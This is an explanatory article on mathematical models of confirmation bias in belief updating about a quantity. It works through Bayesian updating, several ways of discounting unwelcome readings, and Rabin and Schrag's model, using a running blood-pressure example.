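# Confirmation Bias in Updating Beliefs About a Quantity: Mathematical Models and What They Imply

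## What it means to update a belief, and what counts as bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Francis Bacon described it in 1620, writing that the human understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, "draws all things else to support and agree with it". The modern term goes back to experiments on rule-finding that Peter Wason published in 1960. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed the work that followed and used the term for something mostly unwitting. In this sense, a person who tries to weigh the evidence fairly but unknowingly gives more weight to whatever suits their existing view shows the bias, while a lawyer who deliberately argues one side of a case does not.

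Most of that research concerns hypotheses, which are true or false. A smaller mathematical literature deals with quantities, such as next year's sales, a patient's blood pressure, or the size of a drug's effect. With a model, we can calculate how far someone's estimate should move in response to new data, how far a biased person's estimate does move, and where it ends up after a lot of evidence. To identify bias, we need a standard for unbiased updating, which is usually Bayes' rule.

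### Bayes' rule

In Bayes' rule, the prior is what a person believes before seeing the evidence, expressed as a probability for each possible value of the unknown quantity. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given value is the true one. Multiplying the two for each possible value and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior, the person's belief after seeing the evidence.

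Psychologists in the 1960s studied this with bags of coloured poker chips. One bag holds 60% red chips and 40% blue, the other holds the reverse, and the participant does not know which bag the chips are drawn from. The prior for each bag is 0.5. A red chip has a likelihood of 0.6 for the mostly red bag and 0.4 for the other, so after one red draw the posterior for the mostly red bag is 0.6. If twelve draws give eight reds and four blues, the posterior is about 0.84.

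*What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) collects several accuracy-based arguments for treating this rule as the standard. One comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a forecaster who gives an event probability p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not. If the forecaster's probabilities break the laws of probability, some other set of probabilities would have given a lower total penalty whatever happened. Another argument is that people who update by a different rule need larger samples, on average, to become equally accurate.

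However, Bayes' rule does not determine what the prior should be. Cook (2026) points out in *Posterior mean* that choosing a model is partly subjective, but the updating that follows from the model is not. Two people with different priors can therefore see the same evidence, both update correctly, and still disagree.

### The normal case

Let μ be a patient's true average blood pressure. Single readings follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on μ, with standard deviation σ, the noise. The prior for μ is also a bell curve, centred on m₀ with standard deviation s₀. A curve's precision is one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so a narrower curve has higher precision.

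After n readings with average x̄, the posterior is again a bell curve. Its precision is the sum of the precisions that went in:

1/s² = 1/s₀² + n/σ²

The new estimate m is an average of the prior mean and the readings, each weighted by its share of the total precision:

m = w·x̄ + (1 − w)·m₀, where w = (n/σ²) / (1/s₀² + n/σ²)

*Calculating the posterior for the mean of a Normal distribution*, a chapter of course notes from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), gives the estimate in this weighted form. *Mathematical models of confirmation bias* (Baker, 2022) misprints the formula for the posterior mean, dividing by the posterior variance where it should multiply.

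In Baker's running example, a person starts out believing that the pressure is 120 mm Hg, with a standard deviation of 5. The readings centre on 140, with a standard deviation of 10. The prior has precision 1/25, or 0.04, and each reading has precision 1/100, or 0.01, so the prior counts for as much as four readings. After n readings the data have weight n/(n + 4). The table gives this person's estimate when the readings average exactly 140, next to the estimate of a second person who also starts from 120 but is surer of it, with a standard deviation of 2. The second person's prior counts for as much as 25 readings.

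| Readings | Weight on the data (prior sd 5) | Estimate (prior sd 5) | Posterior sd (prior sd 5) | Estimate (prior sd 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 5 | 120 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 124 | 4.5 | 120.8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 130 | 3.5 | 122.8 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 136 | 2.2 | 127.8 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 139.2 | 1.0 | 136.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 139.9 | 0.3 | 139.5 |

The second person learns slowly but updates correctly, giving each reading the weight that its precision warrants. An onlooker might still call this person stubborn for estimating 128 after sixteen readings around 140. After n readings, the gap between the estimate and 140 is 80/(n + 4) for the first person and 500/(n + 25) for the second, and both go to zero as n grows. Unlimited evidence removes the effect of any normal prior except one of complete certainty, which has infinite precision and never moves. With that exception, a person who updates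 correctly has no lasting bias, meaning no gap between the true value and the estimate on which the person finally settles.

The same calculation can be done one reading at a time. The first reading of 140 moves the estimate from 120 to 124, a fifth of the distance. The second moves it a sixth of the remaining distance, to 126.7, and the next two move it to 128.6 and then 130. The steps shrink because the person knows more each time. This pattern is easy to mistake for a bias toward early evidence, but every reading has the same weight in the final estimate, and their order doesn't affect it. Under true primacy, an early reading would count for more than a later one of equal quality, so the final estimate would depend on the order.

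### Bias in the statistician's sense

Statisticians use the word "bias" differently. They define an estimator's bias as its average value over many samples minus the true value. By this definition the first person in the table is biased, because after four readings their estimate averages 130 and the true value is 140, which gives a bias of −10.

Hahn and Harris argue that bias in this sense is often worth having. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance, so by this measure a slightly biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one if its variance is much lower. Their example is estimating the share of a population that will catch a disease. The sample proportion is unbiased. One can instead start from a prior that treats all proportions as equally likely and use the posterior mean, which equals the sample proportion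 after adding one imaginary sick person and one imaginary healthy person. That estimate is biased, but at sample sizes of 5, 10 and 20 it has the smaller error for most possible proportions, and on average over all of them.

The blood-pressure case works the same way. For the patient at 140, combining the prior with the four readings raises the mean squared error from 25, the figure for the plain average of the readings, to about 106. But a patient at 140 lies four prior standard deviations from 120. If the prior is a fair description of the patients being measured, the mean squared error across all of them is 12.5 with the prior and 25 without it. The prior reduces the error for any patient whose true pressure is within about 8.7 mm Hg of 120.

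A lower threshold for action is also not a bias in belief. A doctor who treats at an estimate of 130 because a missed case is worse than a needless prescription may still have the right estimate. Hahn and Harris make this point about mammograms, where the best threshold for referral depends on how common the cancer is and how bad each kind of mistake is. The useful benchmark for models of confirmation bias is therefore the estimate that the person's own prior and a correct likelihood would give, not the truth after a handful of readings or the decision that follows.

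### Search, interpretation and memory

A person can depart from that benchmark at three points, one of which is the search for evidence. In Wason's task, participants saw the triplet 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind it by proposing triplets of their own. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tried only triplets that fitted the guess. The real rule was any increasing numbers, so the experimenter said yes to every triplet and they kept the wrong guess. Someone who measures their blood pressure only on calm mornings does something similar.

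The second point of entry is interpretation. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn gave children and young adults evidence against theories they favoured. Nickerson reports that they often interpreted the same evidence differently depending on whether they liked the theory. Kuhn's participants also showed bias at the third point of entry, memory, as they later tended to remember the evidence as fitting their theories better than it had.

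In the formula, search determines which readings go into the average, memory determines which of them stay there, and interpretation determines how much weight each one gets. The models in this literature are about interpretation. In these models, the person does not control which readings arrive and forgets none of them. This leaves out much of the classic evidence, including Wason's, which concerns search, but it makes the mathematics simpler. A reading's correct weight depends only on its noise, whereas the best reading to take next depends on the effort or expense of taking it and on what decision depends on it. Hahn and Harris warn that standards for search and memory are hard to specify. They also note that most of Wason's participants eventually found the rule, and that people can test positive cases without wishing to be proved right.

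### Four patterns that look alike

Even within interpretation, people use "confirmation bias" to mean several different things. The table shows how far a person's blood pressure estimate moves under each meaning after one reading 20 mm Hg below or above it, for a person who currently believes 120 and for one who believes 150. For illustration, 135 is the line between normal and high pressure.

| Pattern | At 120: reading of 100 / 140 | At 150: reading of 130 / 170 |
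|---|---|---|
| Correct updating, prior sd 5 | −4 / +4 | −4 / +4 |
| Strong prior, sd 2 | −0.8 / +0.8 | −0.8 / +0.8 |
| Conservatism | −2 / +2 | −2 / +2 |
| Wishful updating, low preferred | −4 / +2 | −4 / +2 |
| Confirmation bias in the strict sense | −4 / +2 | −2 / +4 |

The person with a strong prior moves little, equally in both directions, and correctly given what that person believed beforehand.

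Conservatism also means small, even-handed steps, but they are smaller than the person's own prior justifies. In the table, the conservative person has the ordinary prior, with a standard deviation of 5, but treats readings as if their noise were 15 when it is 10. In many of the poker-chip experiments, people were conservative, moving in the right direction but not far enough. According to Hahn and Harris, the cause has never been fully settled. Some participants saw the bags' contents as less distinctive than they were, which is the mistake the conservative person makes in the table, and training that corrected this reduced the conservatism. Others seemed to judge single chips well but make errors when combining many. Conservatism slows learning, but a person whose only mistake is overestimating the noise still reaches 140 eventually.

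In wishful updating, a person who would like the pressure to be low takes low readings at face value and treats high ones as if their noise were 15. The preference doesn't depend on the person's current belief, so someone who already thinks the pressure is 150 still welcomes a reading of 130.

In confirmation bias proper, the favoured side depends on the person's current view. Somebody who thinks the pressure is normal doubts the reading of 140, and somebody who thinks it is high doubts the reading of 130. When the current estimate is 120, this pattern and the wishful one produce identical numbers, so data from people who already believe what they would like to believe cannot tell them apart. That requires data from people whose beliefs and wishes conflict, such as a patient who is convinced of having high blood pressure but would like to be wrong.

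The names of the four patterns do not imply particular motives. Psychologists who study motivated reasoning separate the goal of being accurate from the desire to reach a particular conclusion. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, count the wish to stay consistent with one's own beliefs among such desires, and that wish would produce confirmation bias in the strict sense rather than wishful updating. Nickerson also finds the bias in people with no stake in the answer. Hutmacher and colleagues consider it an open problem how to tell whether a measured bias comes from motivation at all. The four patterns differ in how people weight evidence, which an observer can at least in principle measure without knowing why they do it. Unequal weighting is not always a mistake, since a surprising reading may come from a source that deserves less trust.

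The models do not all describe the same pattern. In a 1999 model by the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag, people sometimes misread signals that conflict with their current beliefs, which is confirmation bias in the strict sense. The title of Baker's paper also refers to confirmation bias, but most of its models fix in advance which readings people discount, on the convention that "low is good". A person in those models who came to believe the value was high would still distrust high readings, which is wishful updating.

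## Discounting observations on the unwelcome side

A person who hopes for low blood pressure can read every number on the dial correctly and still misjudge their blood pressure, because they believe high readings are noisier than they are. Baker coined the phrase "directional discounting" for this and built several models of it. In all of them, the person's mistake is about how reliable each reading is. In most, the readings come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

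In the simplest version the person assigns reading Xᵢ a variance σᵢ² that may differ from σ². Bayes' rule then gives the estimate

m = v(ΣXᵢ/σᵢ² + m₀/s₀²), where 1/v = Σ1/σᵢ² + 1/s₀²

It helps to define a weight w = σ²/σᵢ². A reading that the person takes at face value has weight 1, and one whose variance the person doubles has weight 0.5. As readings accumulate, the prior's share shrinks toward zero and the estimate approaches the weighted average ΣwX/Σw. It settles where the upward and downward pulls cancel:

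E[w(X − m)] = 0

Here E is the average over all the readings the patient could produce. The lasting bias is the distance between μ and the m that solves this equation.

### Exponential weights

In the first model, the person treats a reading X as having variance σ²·exp(b(X − μ)/σ), so its weight is exp(−b(X − μ)/σ). The strength b is zero for an unbiased person. In the running example, where μ is 140 and σ is 10, a person with b = 1 gives a reading of 150 a variance of 272 instead of the correct 100. The same person gives a reading of 130 a variance of 37, and so overweights low readings as well as underweighting high ones.

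We can find the settling point by multiplying the normal density of the readings by the weight. The exponent is −(X − μ)²/2σ² − b(X − μ)/σ, and completing the square turns it into −(X − μ + bσ)²/2σ² + b²/2. Apart from a constant factor, this is a normal density with the same σ and its centre at μ − bσ. Once normalised, the weighted readings of a patient at μ therefore have the same distribution as the unweighted readings of a patient at μ − bσ, which is where the estimate settles. The estimate is 130 for b = 1 and 138 for b = 0.2.

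Baker simulates the case b = 0.2 for a person whose initial estimate is 120 with a standard deviation of 5. On average this person reaches about 134.5 after 16 readings and 137.3 after 100, whereas a correct updater would reach 136 and 139.2. In a single run, a very low reading makes the estimate drop suddenly, because the person takes it to be unusually precise.

The model's weights depend on a reading's distance from the true mean, which seems odd because the person doesn't know the true mean. But the reference point doesn't affect the settling point, because measuring from 120 or 135 instead would multiply every weight by the same constant, which cancels in the weighted average. It does affect how sure the person feels.

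The same method works for percentages, such as the share of people whom a vaccine protects. Suppose reported shares p follow a beta distribution, which is commonly used for numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. If the person weights each report by ((1 − p)/p)^γ, high shares count for less. The weighted reports follow a beta distribution with parameters α − γ and β + γ, so the estimate settles γ/(α + β) below the true mean. With α = 8, β = 2 and γ = 1, the true mean is 80% and the person's estimate settles at 70%.

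### A lopsided likelihood

Exponential weights are a rule for averaging readings and don't correspond to any distribution of readings that the person could believe in. In Baker's next model, the person believes that readings follow a log-gamma distribution, which resembles a lopsided bell curve. Readings far above the true value are thought to be fairly common, and readings far below it almost impossible. The person therefore treats a high reading as weak evidence about the true value and a low reading as strong evidence that the value is low.

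For a candidate true value θ, each reading contributes the following to the log-likelihood, apart from constants:

[1 − exp(−b(X − θ)/σ) − b(X − θ)/σ]/b²

As b approaches zero, this becomes the correct normal log-likelihood, −(X − θ)²/2σ². After many readings, belief concentrates around the θ with the highest average log-likelihood. Setting the derivative of that average to zero shows that exp(−b(X − θ)/σ) must average 1 at this θ. For normal readings centred on μ, this average is exp(b²/2 − b(μ − θ)/σ), which equals 1 when θ = μ − bσ/2. With b = 1, the person in the example settles on 135. The lasting bias is half that of the exponential model with the same b.

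*Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews the general theory of what happens when people apply Bayes' rule to a wrong likelihood. Under fairly mild conditions, their belief concentrates on the parameter value whose predicted distribution is closest to the true one. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true density and the predicted one. The settling point of 135 is the value that minimizes this divergence for a person who is wrong about the noise.

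### A constant variance ratio

The third model has the simplest rule. The person assumes that every reading above their current estimate, no matter how far above, has k times the variance of a reading below it. The wishful updater in the previous section, who took the noise to have a standard deviation of 15 for high readings and 10 for low ones, follows this rule with k = 225/100 = 2.25.

The settling point is now the m at which the average overshoot, divided by k, equals the average shortfall. (The overshoot of a reading below m counts as zero, and so does the shortfall of a reading above it.) For k = 2 in the example, m is 137.2. The average overshoot there is 5.5 mm Hg and the average shortfall is 2.8, so halving the first balances the second. For normal readings the lasting bias is c·σ, where c solves

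(k − 1)·φ(c) = c·[Φ(c) + k·Φ(−c)]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The equation has no closed-form solution, but a few steps of numerical approximation give c.

| Variance ratio k | Noise the person assumes for high readings | Lasting bias | Settling point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1 | 0.28σ | 137.2 |
| 2.25 | 15 | 0.32σ | 136.8 |
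| 4 | 20 | 0.55σ | 134.5 |
| 9 | 30 | 0.86σ | 131.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.72σ | 122.8 |

The lasting bias grows slowly with k. Even a person who thinks high readings have ten times their real noise ends up above the original guess of 120. But modest discounting still matters when there are many readings. A correct updater with the ordinary prior is within 2.8 mm Hg of the truth, on average, after about 25 readings, and a person with k = 2 never gets closer than that.

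Statisticians call the estimate this person settles on an expectile, which Newey and Powell (1987) studied in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*. Ordinary least squares finds the mean, the value with the smallest total squared distance from the data. The expectile at level τ minimises a weighted version of that total, in which squared distances to points above the value get weight τ and those to points below it get 1 − τ. Setting τ = 1/2 gives the mean. A person with variance ratio k settles on the expectile at level 1/(1 + k), which is one third for k = 2 and one fifth for k = 4.

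*Interpreting Expectiles* (Philipps, 2022) describes an expectile above the mean as the value that would be the mean if values above it were more likely than they are. For a person who discounts high readings, the estimate is instead the value that would be the mean if readings above it were less likely than they are. The patient's average pressure would be 137.2 if readings above 137.2 came up half as often, relative to the rest, as they do.

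Holzmann and Klar (2015) prove in *Expectile Asymptotics* that any distribution with a finite mean has exactly one expectile at each level, and that it rises continuously with the level. Because the settling point is an expectile, a person with a constant k has a single settling point for any such distribution, normal or not, and more discounting always moves it further. Holzmann and Klar also show that, when the readings have a finite variance, the estimate is normally distributed around the settling point unless a recorded value falls exactly on that point. This can happen with rounded readings, and then someone who discounts high readings makes larger errors downward than upward.

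In all three models the lasting bias is a multiple of σ. Taking more readings of the same quality does not change it, but using less noisy readings reduces it. If the person applied the same k to averages of four readings, whose noise is σ/2, the lasting bias would be half as large.

### Perceived and actual variance

These people misjudge both the patient's pressure and the precision of their estimates. The perceived variance is the variance of the person's belief. The actual variance is how much the estimate would vary if the person started again with fresh readings from the same patient. After many readings, both variances shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the table gives them in units of σ²/n, their value under correct updating.

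| Model | Settling point | Perceived variance | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, b = 0.2 | 138 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Exponential, b = 1 | 130 | 0.61 | 5.44 |
| Log-gamma, b = 1 | 135 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Constant ratio, k = 2 | 137.2 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| Constant ratio, k = 4 | 134.5 | 2.13 | 1.19 |

The exponential case with b = 1 is the most lopsided. The perceived variance is σ²/(n·E[w]), where E[w] is the average weight. (Baker's preprint misplaces the n in this formula.) E[w] is exp(b²/2), or 1.65, because low readings gain more weight than high ones lose. The person therefore acts as if each reading carried as much information as 1.65 readings, which makes the perceived variance 0.61 times σ²/n.

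The readings are in fact all equally noisy, so weighting them unequally wastes information. The low readings count for so much more than the rest that 100 readings average out the noise only about as well as 37 equally weighted ones would, which multiplies the actual variance by exp(b²), or 2.72. The weights also depend on the values they multiply, so the readings with the largest weights are far below the rest. This multiplies the variance by another 1 + b², or 2, for a total factor of 5.44. After 100 readings, the person's estimate is near 130 mm Hg, with a perceived standard deviation of 0.78, but estimates from fresh sets of 100 readings would have a standard deviation of 2.3. The true value is almost 13 perceived standard deviations from the estimate.

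The low perceived variance of 0.61 depends on measuring the weights from the true mean. If this person measured them from 120, every weight would be multiplied by exp(−2), and the perceived variance would rise to 4.48. The settling point and the actual variance would stay the same.

For models with a full likelihood, the perceived variance is 1/(nD), where D is the curvature of the average log-likelihood at its peak. The actual variance is V/(nD²), where V is the average squared slope of a single reading's log-likelihood at that point. The two variances agree when the likelihood is correct, because V then equals D, but they generally differ when it is wrong, because the readings do not vary in the way the person thinks they do. For the log-gamma person with b = 1, D is 1/σ², the same as for an unbiased person, but V is 1.72 times D.

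Perceived variance can be too high or too low, as *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) confirms for a much wider class of models. People with a constant ratio are underconfident in the narrow sense that their estimates vary less than they believe, because they take low readings at face value and overstate the noise in high ones. Baker also considers a person who overrates low readings by the same factor as they underrate high ones. If that factor is 2, the variance ratio is again 4 and the settling point is again 134.5, but the perceived variance falls to 1.07, slightly below the actual 1.19. The settling point is unchanged because it depends only on the ratio of the variances assigned to high and low readings, while confidence depends on their level.

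A person could correct the perceived variance without correcting the likelihood. Müller's (2013) *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* shows that replacing the belief's variance with the actual one generally leads to better decisions in large samples. That result concerns decisions about the value the belief settles on. The exponential person would make the range around 130 three times as wide, and 140 would still lie far outside it.

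Because the perceived variance shrinks toward zero while the bias remains, these people become increasingly certain of a false value. How much this matters depends on the decision. A biased estimate produces a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question only when the dividing line lies between the settling point and the truth. If 135 separates normal from high pressure, a person whose belief has mean m and standard deviation s thinks the pressure is normal with probability Φ((135 − m)/s). (Baker's version reverses the sign.) With k = 4 and the estimate at its settling point of 134.5, the probability is about 63% after 100 readings, 86% after 1,000 and over 99.9% after 10,000. With k = 2, the estimate settles at 137.2, on the correct side of the line. That person gives a 3% chance of normal pressure after 100 readings, and the chance then falls toward zero.

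### How far one more reading moves the estimate

Two people can settle on the same estimate and still react very differently to the next reading. The table compares three people whose biases all lead them to settle on 135. Each figure is the influence of one more reading multiplied by the number of readings already taken, so 10 means a move of 0.1 mm Hg after 100 readings. The first row is for a correct updater whose estimate happens to be 135 at that moment.

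| Next reading | 115 | 125 | 145 | 155 | 165 | 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | −20 | −10 | +10 | +20 | +30 | +40 |
| Constant ratio, k ≈ 3.5 | −40 | −20 | +5.6 | +11 | +17 | +22 |
| Log-gamma, b = 1 | −64 | −17 | +6.3 | +8.6 | +9.5 | +9.8 |
| Exponential, b = 0.5 | −62 | −19 | +6.9 | +8.3 | +7.6 | +6.1 |

The correct updater's influence function is a straight line through the current estimate. With a constant ratio, the line bends at the estimate and is k times steeper below it than above. Baker calls this influence function a straight line, but gives a formula only for the discounted side.

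For readings above the estimate, the log-gamma curve keeps rising but flattens out, so no high reading can have an influence greater than σ/b, which is 10 here. As readings drop below the estimate, the curve falls more and more steeply.

Under exponential weights the curve rises to a peak, then falls back toward zero. The peak lies σ/b above the settled estimate, at 155 in the table. Beyond it, higher readings move the estimate less, because the weight shrinks faster than the distance grows. With b = 1 the estimate settles on 130 and the peak is at 140, the patient's true pressure. A reading of 170 then moves the estimate only a fifth as far as a reading of 140. This person would respond a little to mildly bad news and almost ignore alarming news.

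Baker thinks that the shape of this curve is the best basis for ordering the models by severity. The order from mildest to worst is constant ratio, log-gamma, exponential, and then any model without a settling point. The lasting bias can't provide this ordering, since it is the same for all three people in the table. The curve's shape is also more useful for telling the models apart in data, because an experimenter could show people readings at several distances and measure how far each one moves their estimates, without waiting for those estimates to settle.

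### Weights that depend on the candidate value

Baker accepts that the exponential model is unrealistic in using a fixed reference point, since people judge evidence against what they currently believe. In the "relative exponential" model, the variance of a reading is σ²·exp(b(X − θ)/σ), where θ is whichever candidate value the person is considering. The log-likelihood of θ is then

−Σ(X − θ)²·exp(−b(X − θ)/σ)/2σ²

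The average log-likelihood per reading can never exceed zero, and it gets arbitrarily close to zero if θ is low enough. Every reading then lies far above θ, so the person gives it almost no weight, and the exponential factor shrinks faster than the squared distance grows. With b = 1 in the running example, the average is −1.65 at the true value of 140, −0.30 at 130, and within a millionth of zero at −60 mm Hg, an impossible pressure. Only the prior limits how far the estimate falls, and its influence weakens with every reading, so the estimate keeps falling and never settles.

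The fall starts later when discounting is weaker. For b = 0.2, the log-likelihood also has a local peak at about 137, and a person with the ordinary prior could stay near it for roughly ten thousand readings. Far lower values still score better eventually.

This result depends on leaving a term out of the log-likelihood. A normal curve with a larger variance is lower as well as wider, so a person who thinks a reading was very noisy should also give a lower probability to that exact reading. The correct log-likelihood therefore includes −b(X − θ)/2σ for each reading, which counts more heavily against θ as θ falls. With this term the peak returns, and for b = 1 it lies at μ − 0.82σ, or about 131.8.

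The estimate also settles if the person weighs each reading only once, against the estimate they hold at the time. The balance condition then becomes E[(X − m)·exp(−b(X − m)/σ)] = 0, whose only solution is m = μ − bσ, as in the first exponential model. So judging readings relative to current belief doesn't by itself make the estimate run away. The runaway in Baker's model happens because the model doesn't penalize a candidate value under which all the evidence is discounted.

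### Discounting by distance alone

A person can also doubt surprising readings without caring which way they point. Baker calls this the "sweet spot" model. The person believes that readings follow a t-distribution with 1/b degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, so they expect an occasional wild reading in either direction. A reading's influence is proportional to

(X − m)/(1 + b(X − m)²/σ²)

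A reading moves the current estimate most when it is σ/√b away. That distance is 10 mm Hg with b = 1 and 20 mm Hg with b = 0.25. Once the estimate has settled with b = 1, a reading 30 mm Hg away moves it about 60% as far as one 10 mm Hg away.

There is no lasting bias, because readings above and below μ are equally common and the person discounts them equally, so their pulls on the estimate cancel only at μ. But the person learns more slowly at the start. If b = 1 and the person begins at 120, readings around 140 are mostly past the sweet spot, and they pull on the estimate a little over a third as hard as they would on a correct updater's. Here too, the perceived variance can be too high or too low. In units of σ²/n, it is 1.45 when the actual variance is 1.31 (b = 1), and 1.42 when the actual variance is 1.89 (b = 4).

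Many statisticians deliberately treat distant readings this way. *Gaussian Process Regression with a Student-t Likelihood* (2011) traces the idea to de Finetti in 1961 and gives a later definition by Anthony O'Hagan. In the simplest case of that definition, as a single reading moves toward infinity, belief approaches what it would have been without that reading. With normal noise, by contrast, a correct updater follows an extreme reading however far it goes. *Robust inversion via semistochastic dimensionality reduction* (2011) describes the influence of the t-distribution as "redescending", meaning it eventually falls back toward zero.

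Direction also plays no part in the economic model in *Belief Bias Identification* (2024). The unknown quantity is a proportion, and a signal is a number of successes in n trials. Each signal has a score for how poorly it confirms the prior, equal to the area under the prior curve between the prior mean and the observed proportion. For a prior centred on 0.5 and worth 18 earlier trials, a signal of 6 successes in 10 scores about 0.30, and 8 in 10 scores 0.50, practically the maximum. A person with confirmation bias reacts more strongly to signals with low scores, whatever outcome they would prefer. For a much vaguer prior, worth four earlier trials, the 8-in-10 signal scores only 0.40. The same evidence therefore counts as more contrary for a person who is surer of their view, whereas in the sweet-spot model only the distance matters.

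### Earlier readings that count for more

None of these rules favours a reading because it came early, so primacy needs a different mechanism. Baker suggests that people might value a reading by how much it reduces their ignorance. In the proposed rule, the person treats the next reading as having variance σ²(σ²/v)^ξ, where v is the current variance of their belief and ξ sets the strength of the effect. The ratio σ²/v is the number of readings the current belief is worth. If that number is N, the next reading gets the weight N^(−ξ), so it counts for less the more the person already knows.

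Each reading therefore adds N^(−ξ) to N, which makes N^(ξ+1) grow by about ξ + 1 per reading. After many readings N is about ((ξ + 1)n)^(1/(ξ+1)), and the variance of the belief falls as n^(−1/(ξ+1)). The variance falls as the usual 1/n when ξ = 0, but only as 1/√n when ξ = 1. Halving the standard deviation then takes sixteen times as many readings instead of four times as many.

The person in the running example starts with a prior worth four readings. With ξ = 1, the first reading of 140 gets only a quarter of its proper weight and moves the estimate to 121.2, whereas a correct updater would move to 124. The 101st reading gets only about 0.07 of its proper weight. After 100 readings averaging 140, the estimate is about 134.6 and the perceived standard deviation is 2.6, compared with 139.2 and 1.0 for a correct updater. After 10,000 readings, the estimate is about 139.4. The estimate has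 no lasting bias, because the weights do not depend on whether readings are high or low, but it approaches the truth very slowly.

When the prior is vague, the rule gives too much weight to the earliest readings. A prior with a standard deviation of 20 carries as much information as a quarter of a reading, so the first reading gets four times its proper weight. It moves the estimate 94% of the way from the prior to the reading, when 80% would be correct. The early readings keep their extra weight, so the order of the evidence affects the estimate, which it never does for a correct updater.

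### Direction comes first

In the directional models, the starting opinion does not affect where the estimate ends. Someone who starts at 120 and someone who starts at 160 both end at 134.5 if they both discount high readings with k = 4. Baker writes that such models "embody the persistence of prior belief". This is true for a while, because discounting unwelcome readings slows the move away from a welcome prior, but in the long run only the preference for low readings persists.

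Two people who distrust high readings can settle on different values if one distrusts them more strongly (137.2 for k = 2, 134.5 for k = 4), but both values are below the truth. People end on opposite sides of the truth only if they discount in opposite directions. With k = 4, an optimist who distrusts high readings settles on 134.5 and a pessimist who distrusts low ones settles on 145.5. The 11 mm Hg gap never closes, and both people become more certain as readings accumulate. Correct updaters who start far apart can also diverge for a time, according to *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026), but over large samples their views converge on average.

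Baker concludes that people who start out believing in high or low values will polarize. That requires an assumption that isn't in the equations, that people's first opinions set the direction of their distrust. Suppose that they do, and that the direction can change later. A person who thinks the pressure is below 135 distrusts high readings, and a person who thinks it is above 135 distrusts low ones. The prior then has a permanent effect. If k is 9, a person who starts at 120 drifts toward 131.4, stays below 135 and keeps distrusting high readings, while a person who starts at 160 drifts toward 148.6 and keeps distrusting low ones.

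With k = 2, the first opinion has no lasting effect. The first person drifts toward 137.2, crosses 135, and starts to distrust low readings instead. Both people then end at 142.8, on the correct side of 135 but above the truth. Under this rule, a first opinion can last forever only if the discounting is strong enough to keep the estimate from crossing 135. In Rabin and Schrag's model, the direction of the bias also follows belief, but the choice is between two hypotheses rather than about a quantity.

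## Misreading evidence that conflicts with the current view

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who is deciding between two hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Its example is a teacher who wants to know which of two pupils is smarter, but the person could also be a patient who wonders whether their blood pressure is high or normal and at first thinks both are equally likely. The patient receives a series of signals, each of which points to "high" or "normal" and is correct with probability a, the signal accuracy, which is above 0.5. Blood pressure readings can serve as signals. If the patient's true average is either 130 or 140 mm Hg and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 mm Hg, a reading falls on the correct side of 135 about 69% of the time.

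While the patient thinks both hypotheses equally likely, they read every signal correctly. Once they favour one, they still read supporting signals correctly, but they misread a signal against it as support with probability q. They don't know that they do this, and they apply Bayes' rule to the signals as they perceived them. If they perceived H signals for "high" and N signals for "normal", their odds that the pressure is high are

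(a/(1 − a))^(H − N)

With a = 0.75, each perceived signal multiplies or divides the odds by 3. A patient who has perceived two more signals for "high" than for "normal" therefore puts the odds at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

Rabin and Schrag mainly had ambiguous evidence in mind. A teacher who thinks well of a pupil may read an unclear exam answer as creative, but read the same answer from another pupil as confused. This can be a reasonable guess about what the pupil meant, but the teacher makes a mistake by then treating the resulting good grade as new evidence that the pupil is clever. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) model this mistake in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. In their model, some signals are ambiguous. The person decides what each one most probably meant given their current view, and remembers only that interpretation. The share of ambiguous signals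 plays the role of q.

### An observer who knows about the bias

To check whether the patient's confidence is justified, Rabin and Schrag imagine an outside observer who uses Bayes' rule correctly. The observer has no evidence of their own, but knows a, q, and how many signals of each kind the patient perceived. The patient is overconfident if the observer gives the patient's view lower odds than the patient does, and underconfident if the observer gives it higher odds.

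Suppose a = 0.75 and q = 0.5. A patient who favours the true hypothesis perceives support with probability a + q(1 − a), or 0.875, and one who favours the false hypothesis does so with probability (1 − a) + qa, or 0.625. When the observer hears that the patient perceived a supporting signal, the observer multiplies the odds by 0.875/0.625, or 1.4, whereas the patient multiplied them by 3. Signals that the patient perceives as opposing the favoured view are always genuine, so the observer gives them the full factor of 3.

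The order of the signals makes a large difference. The table compares two patients who each perceived three signals for "high" and two for "normal", from the perspective of an observer who knows the order.

| Order in which the patient perceived the signals | Patient's probability of "high" | Observer's probability of "high" |
|---|---|---|
| High, high, high, normal, normal | 75% | 40% |
| Normal, normal, high, high, high | 75% | 87% |

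The patient who began with "high" may have misread the second and third signals, so they are overconfident. The patient who began with "normal" only recently switched to believing "high", despite a bias against it, and their second "normal" signal may really have been "high". They are therefore underconfident.

An observer who knows only the totals has to average over all ten possible orders, which gives 60%. Rabin and Schrag prove that such an observer always finds the patient overconfident once the patient has perceived at least two signals and favours one hypothesis. On average, people who now favour a hypothesis have favoured it for longer than they have opposed it, so they have misread more signals in its favour than against it.

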